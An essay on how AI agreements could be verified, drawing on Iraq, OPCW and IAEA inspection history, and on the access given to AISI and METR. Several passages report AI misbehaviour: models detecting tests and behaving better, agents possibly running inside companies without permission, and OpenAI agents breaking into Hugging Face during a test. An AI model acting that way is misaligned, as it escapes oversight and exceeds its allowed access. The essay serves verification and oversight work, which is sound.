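Test code could cheat in either direction. The developer might get a hidden instruction into it that gives one model a good score, or the examiner might use the score to smuggle out secrets. The amount that one result can carry has a strict limit:

bits per test ≤ log₂(number of possible results)

A score between 0 and 1, reported to six decimal places, has about a million possible values, so each test can leak about 20 bits. Stealing a one-terabyte set of weights through these scores would take about 400 billion tests. But a useful training method might fit into 100 characters, or 800 bits, which would take only 40 tests to leak, or 800 tests if the output were only pass or fail. Restricting the output therefore protects weights very well but training methods much less well, so the number of tests needs a limit too.

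Both sides can read the test code, but the programs and chips it runs on also have to be sound. The British and Norwegian team ran into this problem with a battery-powered instrument. An Nvidia H100 AI chip has about 80 billion transistors, too many for anyone to inspect individually, while the processor that Kütt and Glaser chose has 4,200. Harack and colleagues discuss the problem under the heading "Who watches the watchers?" A partial answer, based on their list of good practices, is to keep the infrastructure transparent and only the test content secret.

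An AI model could also do the checking. It would read a company's code and logs inside the sealed centre, answer one agreed question and retain nothing it had read. This might work for rules too complicated for a fixed test, such as a limit on automated AI research. But the two sides would have to trust the model, and they can't check its weights by reading them, as they could with a short program. The inspected company might also plant text in its logs to mislead the model.

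### Chips that report on themselves

Confidential computing is the closest of these designs to everyday use. A protected part of the chip decrypts the model and runs the code, and the machine's owner can't normally look inside. The chip then uses a secret key, built in by its maker, to sign a statement of which code it ran. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, this already works on a limited scale for low-sensitivity tasks, using chips such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell.

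Lawfare is more optimistic. It reports that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has piloted the approach with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and argues that the approach could be applied at scale now. The two views differ mainly because they assume different attackers. Anthropic had agreed to take part in the pilot, whereas a government determined to cheat would own the chips and could spend months in a laboratory trying to extract a key. With that key, it could sign false statements about any code. China would also have to trust keys installed by an American company.

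Mathematical proof could in principle avoid this dependence on the chip. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by China's Tsinghua University, points out that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. But by one rough estimate, proving a large model's output takes about a million times as much computing as producing it. In practice, a developer could prove only a small random sample of outputs, perhaps chosen by the inspectors after the model had produced them.

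Narrow-purpose hardware would leave the existing chips in place and monitor them from outside. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, and a separate trusted computer checks whether the data fits the declared jobs. Power meters could give a cruder estimate of how much work the chips are doing. Another design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

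They also describe a simpler device that limits how fast data can leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The limit would be high enough to send a model's answers to users but too low for the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors would not need to see any code.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed several missing pieces, including suitable taps, small trusted clusters, and a way to show from the traffic that a cluster ran only its declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) works on one of these, proposing a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from the recordings whether the cluster had broken a rule.

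*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets standards for confirming that a data centre is only running finished models and not training new ones. Inspectors would have to account for over 95% of the chips' computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so thoroughly that hidden messages could use less than 0.01% of the channel. Any one of these might be enough, but the author knew of no prototype that achieved any of them.

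Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable but could be after five years of serious work. The nuclear record is a reason for some caution about that estimate. Experts spent decades on a plutonium barrier, a machine for answering three fixed questions about an object that doesn't change, without agreeing on one. AI engineers have far more money, as well as commercial demand for secure chips, but they also have to deal with new models and chips every year.

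### Letting rival inspectors see nearly everything

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a much quicker method called whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could walk through offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. AI models would help them search this material for violations.

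Companies already keep most of these records, and AI Frontiers says many also record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors would need little new technology. They could also enforce rules that chip meters can't, such as a ban on letting AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. An inspector who reads a team's messages and sees its experiments is much more likely to recognise such work than one who sees only electricity use. Scher and Thiergart say more generally that physical access can often replace missing technology.

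The proposal responds to worries about espionage by arguing that official inspectors would take little that foreign spies couldn't steal anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and share discoveries on internal message boards. Foreign agents can bribe or threaten staff, break into networks, or tamper with equipment before delivery. A country that raced ahead would therefore soon lose its methods to its rival, even without inspections.

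This is partly convincing, but spies get fragments, often late, and may not know whether they are genuine. Whole-lab inspectors would get complete, current records and could ask the staff to explain them. They would also see how the company protects its weights, which could help their government steal the weights too. And if rival intelligence services really did already see that much, they would know a good deal about violations without any inspectors.

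Governments act as if these losses matter. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American officials publicising reports that Chinese developers had stolen AI models, and Chinese authorities telling users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance.

The proposal doesn't cover how inspectors would handle military work, which is harder still. A company or data centre may serve the armed forces as well as ordinary customers. Inspectors who could read everything would see military secrets, but if the host could close off the military part, a forbidden project could move there. AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, but the hosts could cover the warheads before a count, so that precedent supports narrow access better than unrestricted access.

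It is uncertain whether leaders would consent. AI Frontiers expects them to change their minds if AI causes a serious shock, because mass unemployment or an out-of-control model could hurt both countries wherever it began. It also argues that a country that refused would struggle to hide its projects or protect them from theft and sabotage. But the threat of sabotage could also make governments less willing to consent, because a government that expected attacks on its data centres would be reluctant to let the likely attacker study them.

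The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the AI talks agreed at the US–China summit of May 2026 are already vulnerable to worries about access and security. Whole-lab inspection looks more plausible as an emergency measure between frightened governments than as the first job of a new international body. A national government could try it sooner with its own inspectors, who at least wouldn't work for a foreign rival.

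### When better detection exposes more

Even with much narrower monitoring, better analysis tools help rivals extract secrets as well as helping inspectors, as War on the Rocks described in August 2026. The article's example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint office would compare reports of chip use with other evidence.

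Suppose a company reports 20 million chip-hours a week for ten weeks, then 5 million for three weeks, then 20 million again. An inspector only wants to know whether the company declared its training run. A rival analyst could combine the same figures with job advertisements, satellite images and electricity use to estimate when the run ended and when a new model might appear. If some chips often went offline, the analyst could also judge how reliable the country's data centres were. Better software would make these estimates more accurate.

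The article draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missiles in silos with biotechnology. Outsiders can easily recognise a silo, and it has no civilian use. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI data centres fall in between, because they are large and visible but do permitted and forbidden work on the same chips.

The War on the Rocks article therefore argues that monitoring should be filterable. Equipment and rules should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The article cautions that nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined state, and that no method of checking will persuade a country to accept limits if it expects a lasting advantage from winning.

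The argument is strongest against detailed reports that leave the site and weaker against an information barrier, which analyzes the data inside a box and releases only the answer. Better software inside the box could detect more without giving a rival more data. But both sides would have to approve each new version, and more sophisticated software is harder to check, so they would have more doubt about the machine.

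If the readings are erased, nobody can look at them again when the two sides disagree about a result. The raw data could instead stay in the host's building under two locks, one for each side, and both sides could agree in advance when to open it and when to destroy it. Future analysis tools would then pose a risk only until the agreed destruction date. The host could still break in or destroy the data early, so the locks would need seals that the inspectors could check, and the agreement would have to treat a broken seal as a violation.

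## Impartial staff and findings that survive dispute

Even with a sealed machine, people must decide what its output means, and a rival state will accept their decision only if it trusts them. That trust depends partly on who pays the inspectors, who can dismiss them, and who supplied the tip that sent them to a building. In Iraq, the United Nations relied first on inspectors lent by governments and later on its own employees.

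### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. An IAEA unit called the Action Team dealt with the nuclear programme. Neither had enough specialists, so governments lent them some.

Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who became the Action Team's deputy leader, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that virtually all of the team's American inspectors belonged to the US intelligence community. Inspectors stopped in Bahrain on the way to Iraq for briefings by Western intelligence officers, and again on the way home to report what they had seen. In September 1991 a team that was about 90% American raided two office buildings and found reports describing the bomb programme.

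Without borrowed staff and other outside help, the inspectorate would have looked more neutral in 1991 but discovered much less. Kelley thinks the Action Team almost certainly would not have found Iraq's enrichment plants without satellite images and American experts. European centrifuge specialists also brought the serial numbers of machines that companies had sold to Iraq.

In March 1999 a UN panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim concluded that UNSCOM and the Action Team had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own work, but later evidence supported their conclusion.

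Governments could also use tips to put pressure on inspectors. In 1992 informants claimed that Iraq had buried highly enriched uranium in graveyards. The claim did not fit the technical evidence, and digging up graves would have caused an uproar. Kelley recalls that such stories then appeared in the press as evidence that the inspectors were timid. Others alleged that weapons factories lay under Saddam Hussein's palaces, until inspectors visited the palaces in 1998 and found none. An AI body would receive similar tips about hidden data centres. It could record who supplied each tip and what inspectors found, and would gradually learn whose information to trust.

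### Hidden antennas in the camera network

UNSCOM's cameras eventually covered more than 300 sites. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them. The antennas intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, and most of these messages had nothing to do with banned weapons.

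UNSCOM's leaders knew about a separate operation that eavesdropped on Iraqi communications about hiding things from inspectors. But the United States did not tell UNSCOM's Swedish head, Rolf Ekéus, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler, about the antennas. Gellman's sources said the CIA did tell Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both men. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the secretive engineer in charge of the relays, and Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

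American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting international inspections. They went ahead because the stakes were high and discovery seemed unlikely. Yet an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed coded transmissions and guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN headquarters. Britain intercepted the agent's message and asked the United States for an explanation.

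The story depends heavily on anonymous officials, and Ekéus doubted it, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and should have noticed anything odd. A White House spokesman acknowledged intelligence gathering but insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

Gellman's report appeared in March 1999, after the inspectors had gone, so it cannot have caused the loss of access. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iraq had already accused UNSCOM of spying, barred its American employees and put a growing number of "presidential sites" off limits. Iraq ended cooperation in October 1998. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, shortly before American and British air strikes, and never returned. Iraq may well have used the spying charge as an excuse, since it also had weapons secrets to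 protect. But the charge turned out to be largely true, which made it much harder to argue for sending UNSCOM back.

An AI body could repeat the mistake even with jointly designed network taps, if one country's engineers then installed and repaired them alone.

### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favour and four abstained. Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, became its chairman.

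The organisational plan in United Nations (2000) made most of UNMOVIC's staff UN employees on UN pay. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from a government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC could accept experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. Other specialists went on a roster, took UNMOVIC's training and received a UN contract when the commission needed them.

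Blix also promised that intelligence would flow only one way, from governments to UNMOVIC, according to the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. This left governments with less to gain from sharing. In 2002 the Action Team received useful intelligence from only one government besides the United States, Kelley writes, and much of the American material was ten years old. Better intelligence would also have revealed little.

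People who work for the UN may be loyal to a government instead. When Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan in 1995, UNSCOM brought a contract interpreter to the interview. Kamel ordered the man out, saying "He works for me!" Kelley complains that the UN had few ways of vetting its employees. An AI body could check its recruits' finances and past employers, but it would often need help from their own governments, and a government that had placed a spy would vouch for that person.

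UNMOVIC also lost experience in the change of staff, because about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professionals had left by April 2000. Iraq then kept inspectors out until late 2002, which gave the new organisation time to train people and study UNSCOM's files. When inspections resumed, the United States was assembling an army on Iraq's borders, and Iraq let the teams into every site promptly. Blix told the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003) that Iraq's behaviour "may well be due to the strong outside pressure", and he did not credit the reforms.

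### What inspectors reported before the war

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in 111 days. It found no stocks of banned weapons beyond a small number of empty chemical munitions. When it looked for the mobile biological laboratories that intelligence agencies had described, it found food-testing vehicles and containers of seed-processing equipment.

UNMOVIC also ruled against Iraq. Iraq claimed its Al Samoud 2 missile stayed within the permitted range of 150 kilometres, but an international panel of experts calculated that it could fly farther. By 7 March 2003, Iraq had destroyed 34 of the missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision. The decision is good evidence of impartiality, because UNMOVIC was disputing American claims at the same time.

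On 7 March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Blix was more cautious about chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had still not accounted for some of the anthrax and nerve agent it had once declared. It had probably destroyed them in 1991, but it had kept poor records or was withholding the records it had. UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted its terms. Blix said resolving the main questions would take months, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

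The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for over a year. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy head, led it by the end. He concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles by December 1991 and had not revived its programmes (Los Angeles Times, 2004). He also said that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild them once sanctions ended (PBS).

The inspectors' factual reports therefore held up very well. The Arms Control Association goes a little further, crediting UNMOVIC with verifying that Iraq had essentially disarmed, but Blix did not tell the Security Council that. He reported that inspectors had found almost nothing and that important questions remained open. Supporters of the war could read this as a sign of guilt, and opponents as a sign of innocence. An AI verification body could make its reports harder to misuse by listing separately what inspectors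 found, what they looked for but did not find, and what they could not examine.

### From sample to verdict

Honest inspectors can still make a false accusation. Several of the IAEA's environmental samples appeared to show forbidden nuclear work in Iraq, but other samples at the IAEA had contaminated them. A single particle can be enough to cause such an error. The agency later introduced strict rules to prevent contamination.

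Protecting a finding from dispute usually begins with a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a sample and when. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors seal and number the container while the host watches, and the host may keep part of the sample. If the rest has to leave the country, at least two approved laboratories analyse it. They also receive control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, without knowing which is which.

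Agreement between laboratories protects against only some errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that each laboratory wrongly finds a banned chemical in 2% of clean samples, and that its errors are independent of the other's:

chance that both laboratories are wrong = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

But if inspectors contaminate 1% of samples before dividing them, both laboratories will correctly identify the contaminant and the accusation will still be false. Errors of this kind would be 25 times as common. Inspectors therefore carry clean "blanks" from the site to the laboratory.

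In an AI evaluation, a cryptographic fingerprint could replace the seal, and two teams could test identical copies of a model. Both teams would be wrong if the developer had supplied a different model from the one it uses, or if the model detected the tests and behaved better than usual. The body could check the testers with its own controls, such as one model with a hidden dangerous skill and one without, to see whether they could tell the two apart.

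After an ordinary inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the team has ten days to write a factual report. The report goes to the head of the OPCW with any written comments from the inspected state attached. Similarly, a country investigating an air crash sends its draft report to the other countries involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. The investigators then either change the report or, if the other country wishes, attach its comments.

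Findlay (2020), in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, explains that the secretariats of WMD treaty organisations collect and analyse evidence, while governing bodies made up of member states decide whether a state has broken the treaty. This keeps staff out of the vote, but a state with enough allies can lose the factual argument and still avoid a finding of non-compliance.

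A verification body also has to preserve evidence for later reviewers. In the late 1990s, the IAEA lost its day-to-day files on South Africa's dismantled weapons programme. Some turned up in 2008, but someone shredded them. In Iraq, inspectors destroyed centrifuge parts before examining them fully because they feared their mission might end early.

### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive, dozens of people died in the rebel-held town of Douma, near Damascus. Videos showed bodies in an apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. A second cylinder lay on a bed in another building. Opponents of the government said a helicopter had dropped both cylinders, while Syria and its ally Russia said someone had staged the scene.

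The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets on 14 April, a week before OPCW inspectors first reached the site. The custody record began when the inspectors collected the evidence, so it could not show what had happened to it in the previous two weeks. The inspectors also never examined the bodies.

Their final report, in March 2019, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, so the laboratories looked for compounds it leaves in materials such as wood. They found no nerve agent. Outside engineers calculated that the damage to the buildings was consistent with falling cylinders. The team had no mandate to say who was responsible.

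Two months later, an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked. Henderson had concluded that the cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. An email that Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the investigation, had written in June 2018 leaked later. Whelan objected that a draft of the interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine, left out how low some of the concentrations were, and played down symptoms that did not seem to fit. The interim report published in July 2018 was more cautious than the draft.

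The OPCW asked outside investigators to look into the leaks. In February 2020 they found that both men had broken confidentiality rules. The OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, said the two men were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. He also said Henderson had played only a minor supporting role, and that most of the analysis took place after Whelan left the organisation in August 2018. The two men disputed this account. In a recorded statement to an informal UN Security Council meeting, Henderson said he had worked in Douma and that the final report contradicted what the team there had understood.

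The inquiry dealt with the leaks and the men's roles, so it could not settle whether the men were right about the chemistry or the cylinders. A separate OPCW team, set up to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, addressed those questions in January 2023. It examined 70 samples, 66 witness statements and simulations of the cylinders' fall, and considered whether someone had staged the attack. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people it had identified by name. Russia and the Syrian government rejected the finding. After that government fell in December 2024, medics from Douma told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them into denying the attack.

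The evidence now favours the OPCW's main conclusion, because the second team had more information and tested the rival explanation directly. But that team also belonged to the OPCW, and it reported nearly four years after the leak. An outside panel with access to the full file could have answered the two men in 2019. The OPCW had rules for punishing a leak but no accepted way for an inspector to disagree in public, so critics could present every leaked page as something it had tried to hide.

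### Iran's closed sites

The IAEA's experience in Iran shows that a body can be technically credible and still lose access. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of the month.

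The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published a text of the agency's latest report, which describes what happened next. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the most important ones. On 20 November 2025, the day the IAEA's board demanded more information, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

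By mid-November 2026, inspectors had recently visited only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the 2025 attacks, the IAEA had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, fairly close to weapons-grade. It no longer knows where that material is or what condition it is in. In its report of 13 November, the agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, though it does not accuse Iran of doing so.

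The board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, but that did not reopen the sites either. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not enter the damaged facilities until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met, as Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported. Three days later the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had lost continuous knowledge of the uranium stocks about 18 months earlier.

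Better staff or laboratories would not have solved this problem. A government that expects more attacks has a reason to keep everyone away from a bombed site, because a visit can reveal what the bombs missed. Data centres could also become targets in a war. An AI agreement could specify in advance which instruments keep recording after an attack, how soon inspectors return, and how the operator must account for any gap in monitoring. A government at war might ignore those rules, but other states would have an agreed standard for judging its refusal.

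### How treaties have chosen their inspectors

In April 2026, researchers compared inspection arrangements during a two-day event organised by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, used the same 99 verification arrangements as Andersson Sundén and colleagues, dating from 1959 to 2015, but counted 31 agreements among them instead of 33. They sorted the arrangements by the number of parties and the type of inspector. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

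| Who inspects | Two-party agreements | Agreements with more parties |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | 20 |
| A body created by the treaty, or an existing outside body | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

They conclude that the number of parties is the dominant predictor of inspection type. The association is strong, but even in the larger agreements the parties did slightly more than half of the inspecting. Always guessing that the parties inspected each other would be right 78 times out of 99, and knowing the number of parties would not improve that score.

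The method also limits the conclusion. The team published cross-tabulations, which count how often two features occur together, but no statistical model to separate the effect of the number of parties from other influences, such as the type of weapon or the period. Several arrangements often come from the same treaty, so there are fewer than 99 independent cases.

Institutions handled nine of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections but only 21 of the 99 arrangements overall. Governments seem to prefer a neutral inspector when one of them makes an accusation. Thirteen cases are suggestive evidence at best, and governments may not use a right to challenge inspections, just as they have not used the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

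Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin by overseeing AI laboratories directly while they prepare an international inspectorate. That may be sensible, but the two-party treaties are weak evidence for it. Those treaties were between two states that could each retaliate if the other cheated, whereas a government supervising a company in its own territory can rely on the law.

### Staff, money and dissent in an AI body

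An AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Fifty engineers at the bottom of the industry range would cost $25 million a year, about twice UNMOVIC's budget in 2005. A group of governments could afford this, though they may dislike paying inspectors more than their own ministers. Some specialists would accept lower pay because they believe in the work.

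The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years. Even if everyone stays the full term, a team of 70 loses ten people a year, and its members average only about three and a half years' experience in the organisation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the limit for a brain drain. In AI, some turnover is useful because knowledge of older models goes out of date. An AI verification body could let technical staff renew their contracts after an outside review and keep the limit for senior managers, whose posts governments compete to fill.

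People who know they must leave also have to think about their next employer. Rules on jobs could cover both ends of an inspector's service:

- New staff sell any shares in AI companies and do not inspect a former employer for several years. The body publishes the number of staff who came from each company.
- Staff report job offers from inspected companies as soon as they receive them and stop working on those companies' cases.
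- Departing inspectors wait a year before joining a company they inspected, on full pay. For someone who has served seven years, this adds about 14% to the total salary bill.

A longer wait would offer more protection but deter the best applicants. The body could still borrow specialists with rare skills, as the Action Team did when it needed a dam engineer and military divers. But it should pay them itself during the loan, and their home government should not be able to recall them over a finding it dislikes.

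Funding can also be a means of control. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, campaigned to remove its first head, José Bustani. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani believed that his attempt to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have required it to admit inspectors, had interfered with plans for war. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. He has since supported the Douma dissenters.

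An AI body could set its budget for several years at a time and keep a reserve at least as large as its biggest member's annual contribution. Inspected companies should not choose or directly pay the team that examines them. The UN paid for inspections in Iraq with money from Iraqi oil sales, held in a fund the UN controlled. A small levy on sales of advanced AI chips could work similarly, but income would rise and fall with the chip market, and chip-making countries could still threaten to stop collecting the levy.

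Inspectors would probably disagree more often in AI than in chemistry, because tests of dangerous abilities are new and experts often interpret the same result differently. Any member of an inspection team could have the right to write a technical dissent based on evidence in the file. Two or three outside reviewers would answer it, and the governing body would receive both documents with the main report. A public version would follow, with the inspected party's secrets removed. Inspectors would be protected from punishment for using this procedure, but not for leaking secrets.

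A government could plant an inspector to dissent from every finding it dislikes. Publishing an answer to each dissent would make weak objections easier to recognise, and reporting the number of dissents each year would expose any pattern. The reviewers would also need a deadline of perhaps 30 days, because a party that expects a bad report benefits from delay.

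## What AI evaluators have been allowed to see

Several organisations already examine unreleased AI models, mainly government institutes in Britain and the United States and the non-profit METR. Their record is the closest evidence of how much an AI company will show an outsider. But the companies mostly chose these evaluators themselves, and parties inspected by a treaty body could not expect to choose their inspectors.

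### The British and American institutes

Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It has its own technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to the Greek news site Reporter. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the US Commerce Department. In August 2024, under an earlier name, CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

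Neither institute gained a legal right to demand a model. The company decides which version to hand over and how long before launch, so the institute may have only days to test it, or may test a different version from the one the public gets.

Companies have practical reasons to give evaluators access. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in an OpenAI product, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI also gave AISI unpublished details of its safeguards and versions of its models that would not refuse harmful requests. These versions help evaluators because an ordinary model's refusal doesn't show whether it lacks a dangerous skill or is only declining to use it.

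The two institutes have tested some models together before release, beginning with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. A wider network of institutes from Europe, Asia, Africa, Australia and North America has run joint tests since November 2024. Its first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, and its second compared how well safeguards worked in different languages. Members learned how much small differences in method can change a score, which an international body would need to know. But no company had to reveal a secret for these early exercises, so they gave members practice in agreeing on results but little evidence about access.

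### Washington blocks AISI, then relents

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved partners, but AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, although similar American organisations got access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to anyone outside the United States. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

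The reason became clearer three weeks later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give AISI their new models until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

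A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* also quotes the official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's earlier test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that account only if American officials had reviewed the model first or the policy was newer than the official implied.

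The timing was awkward for Britain because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the UN General Assembly that week, proposing that AISI take a leading role in international AI safety. British officials played down the effect and said they were working closely with Washington.

The block did not last long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to CNA. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would again be able to test the latest models before release. He had lobbied for the change, and said a recent summit with King Charles had helped by bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported.

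AISI had three years of experience, more money than any comparable government body and good relations with both companies. It still lost access for several weeks because of a request that, as far as anyone has reported, had no legal force. Nobody accused it of leaking a secret or getting a result wrong. An international body could therefore do everything well and still depend for access on the government of the country where the developers are based.

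The American argument for going first also has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help a foreign government break into American networks before anyone has fixed those flaws. This argument would be stronger against an international inspectorate with Chinese or Russian staff. An agreement could give the home government a head start of perhaps two weeks, with a fixed end so that the government couldn't use it to block inspection indefinitely.

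### METR's report on four companies

Private evaluators have sometimes seen more than governments, because companies have let them examine models that were never meant for release. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, had much less to work with in 2023, when it tested early versions of GPT-4. It couldn't train the model further to find out what the model could do, never received the final version, and worked under a non-disclosure agreement.

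By early 2026 METR was able to assess Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) could have started running inside these companies without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could have on a small scale, but could not have made the operation very hard to stop.

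Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. Each also shared unpublished information about what its models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving.

METR first wrote a confidential report for each company, and the company decided which unpublished facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more independence than some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit its reports for approval.

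Companies still had two strong protections. Any of them could withdraw without explanation until it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. If, for example, six companies had started and the two with the most worrying results had withdrawn, the public would have read a report on the remaining four without knowing that the other two had taken part. A verification body could avoid this by publishing the list of participants before the work begins.

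Companies could also redact or anonymise their unpublished information. METR included a redaction statement at the front of the report, disclosing whether the companies had removed anything that METR judged important to the report's conclusions. METR acknowledges that companies also removed some interesting supporting details, which the text does not mark because METR did not consider them important enough. A redaction statement is therefore useful, but it only covers gaps that the evaluator thinks matter.

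### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices finding out what the agents had done. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

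The day before it agreed on terms with OpenAI, METR published a description of the access a thorough investigation would need. As The Decoder summarised it, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI provided the records and interviews with nine researchers, but METR couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

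Locking up a dangerous model is sensible, but it meant METR could only describe what the agents had done, not test what they would do in a slightly different situation. An AI agreement could require a company to preserve such a model in a sealed system, where inspectors could run it under supervision.

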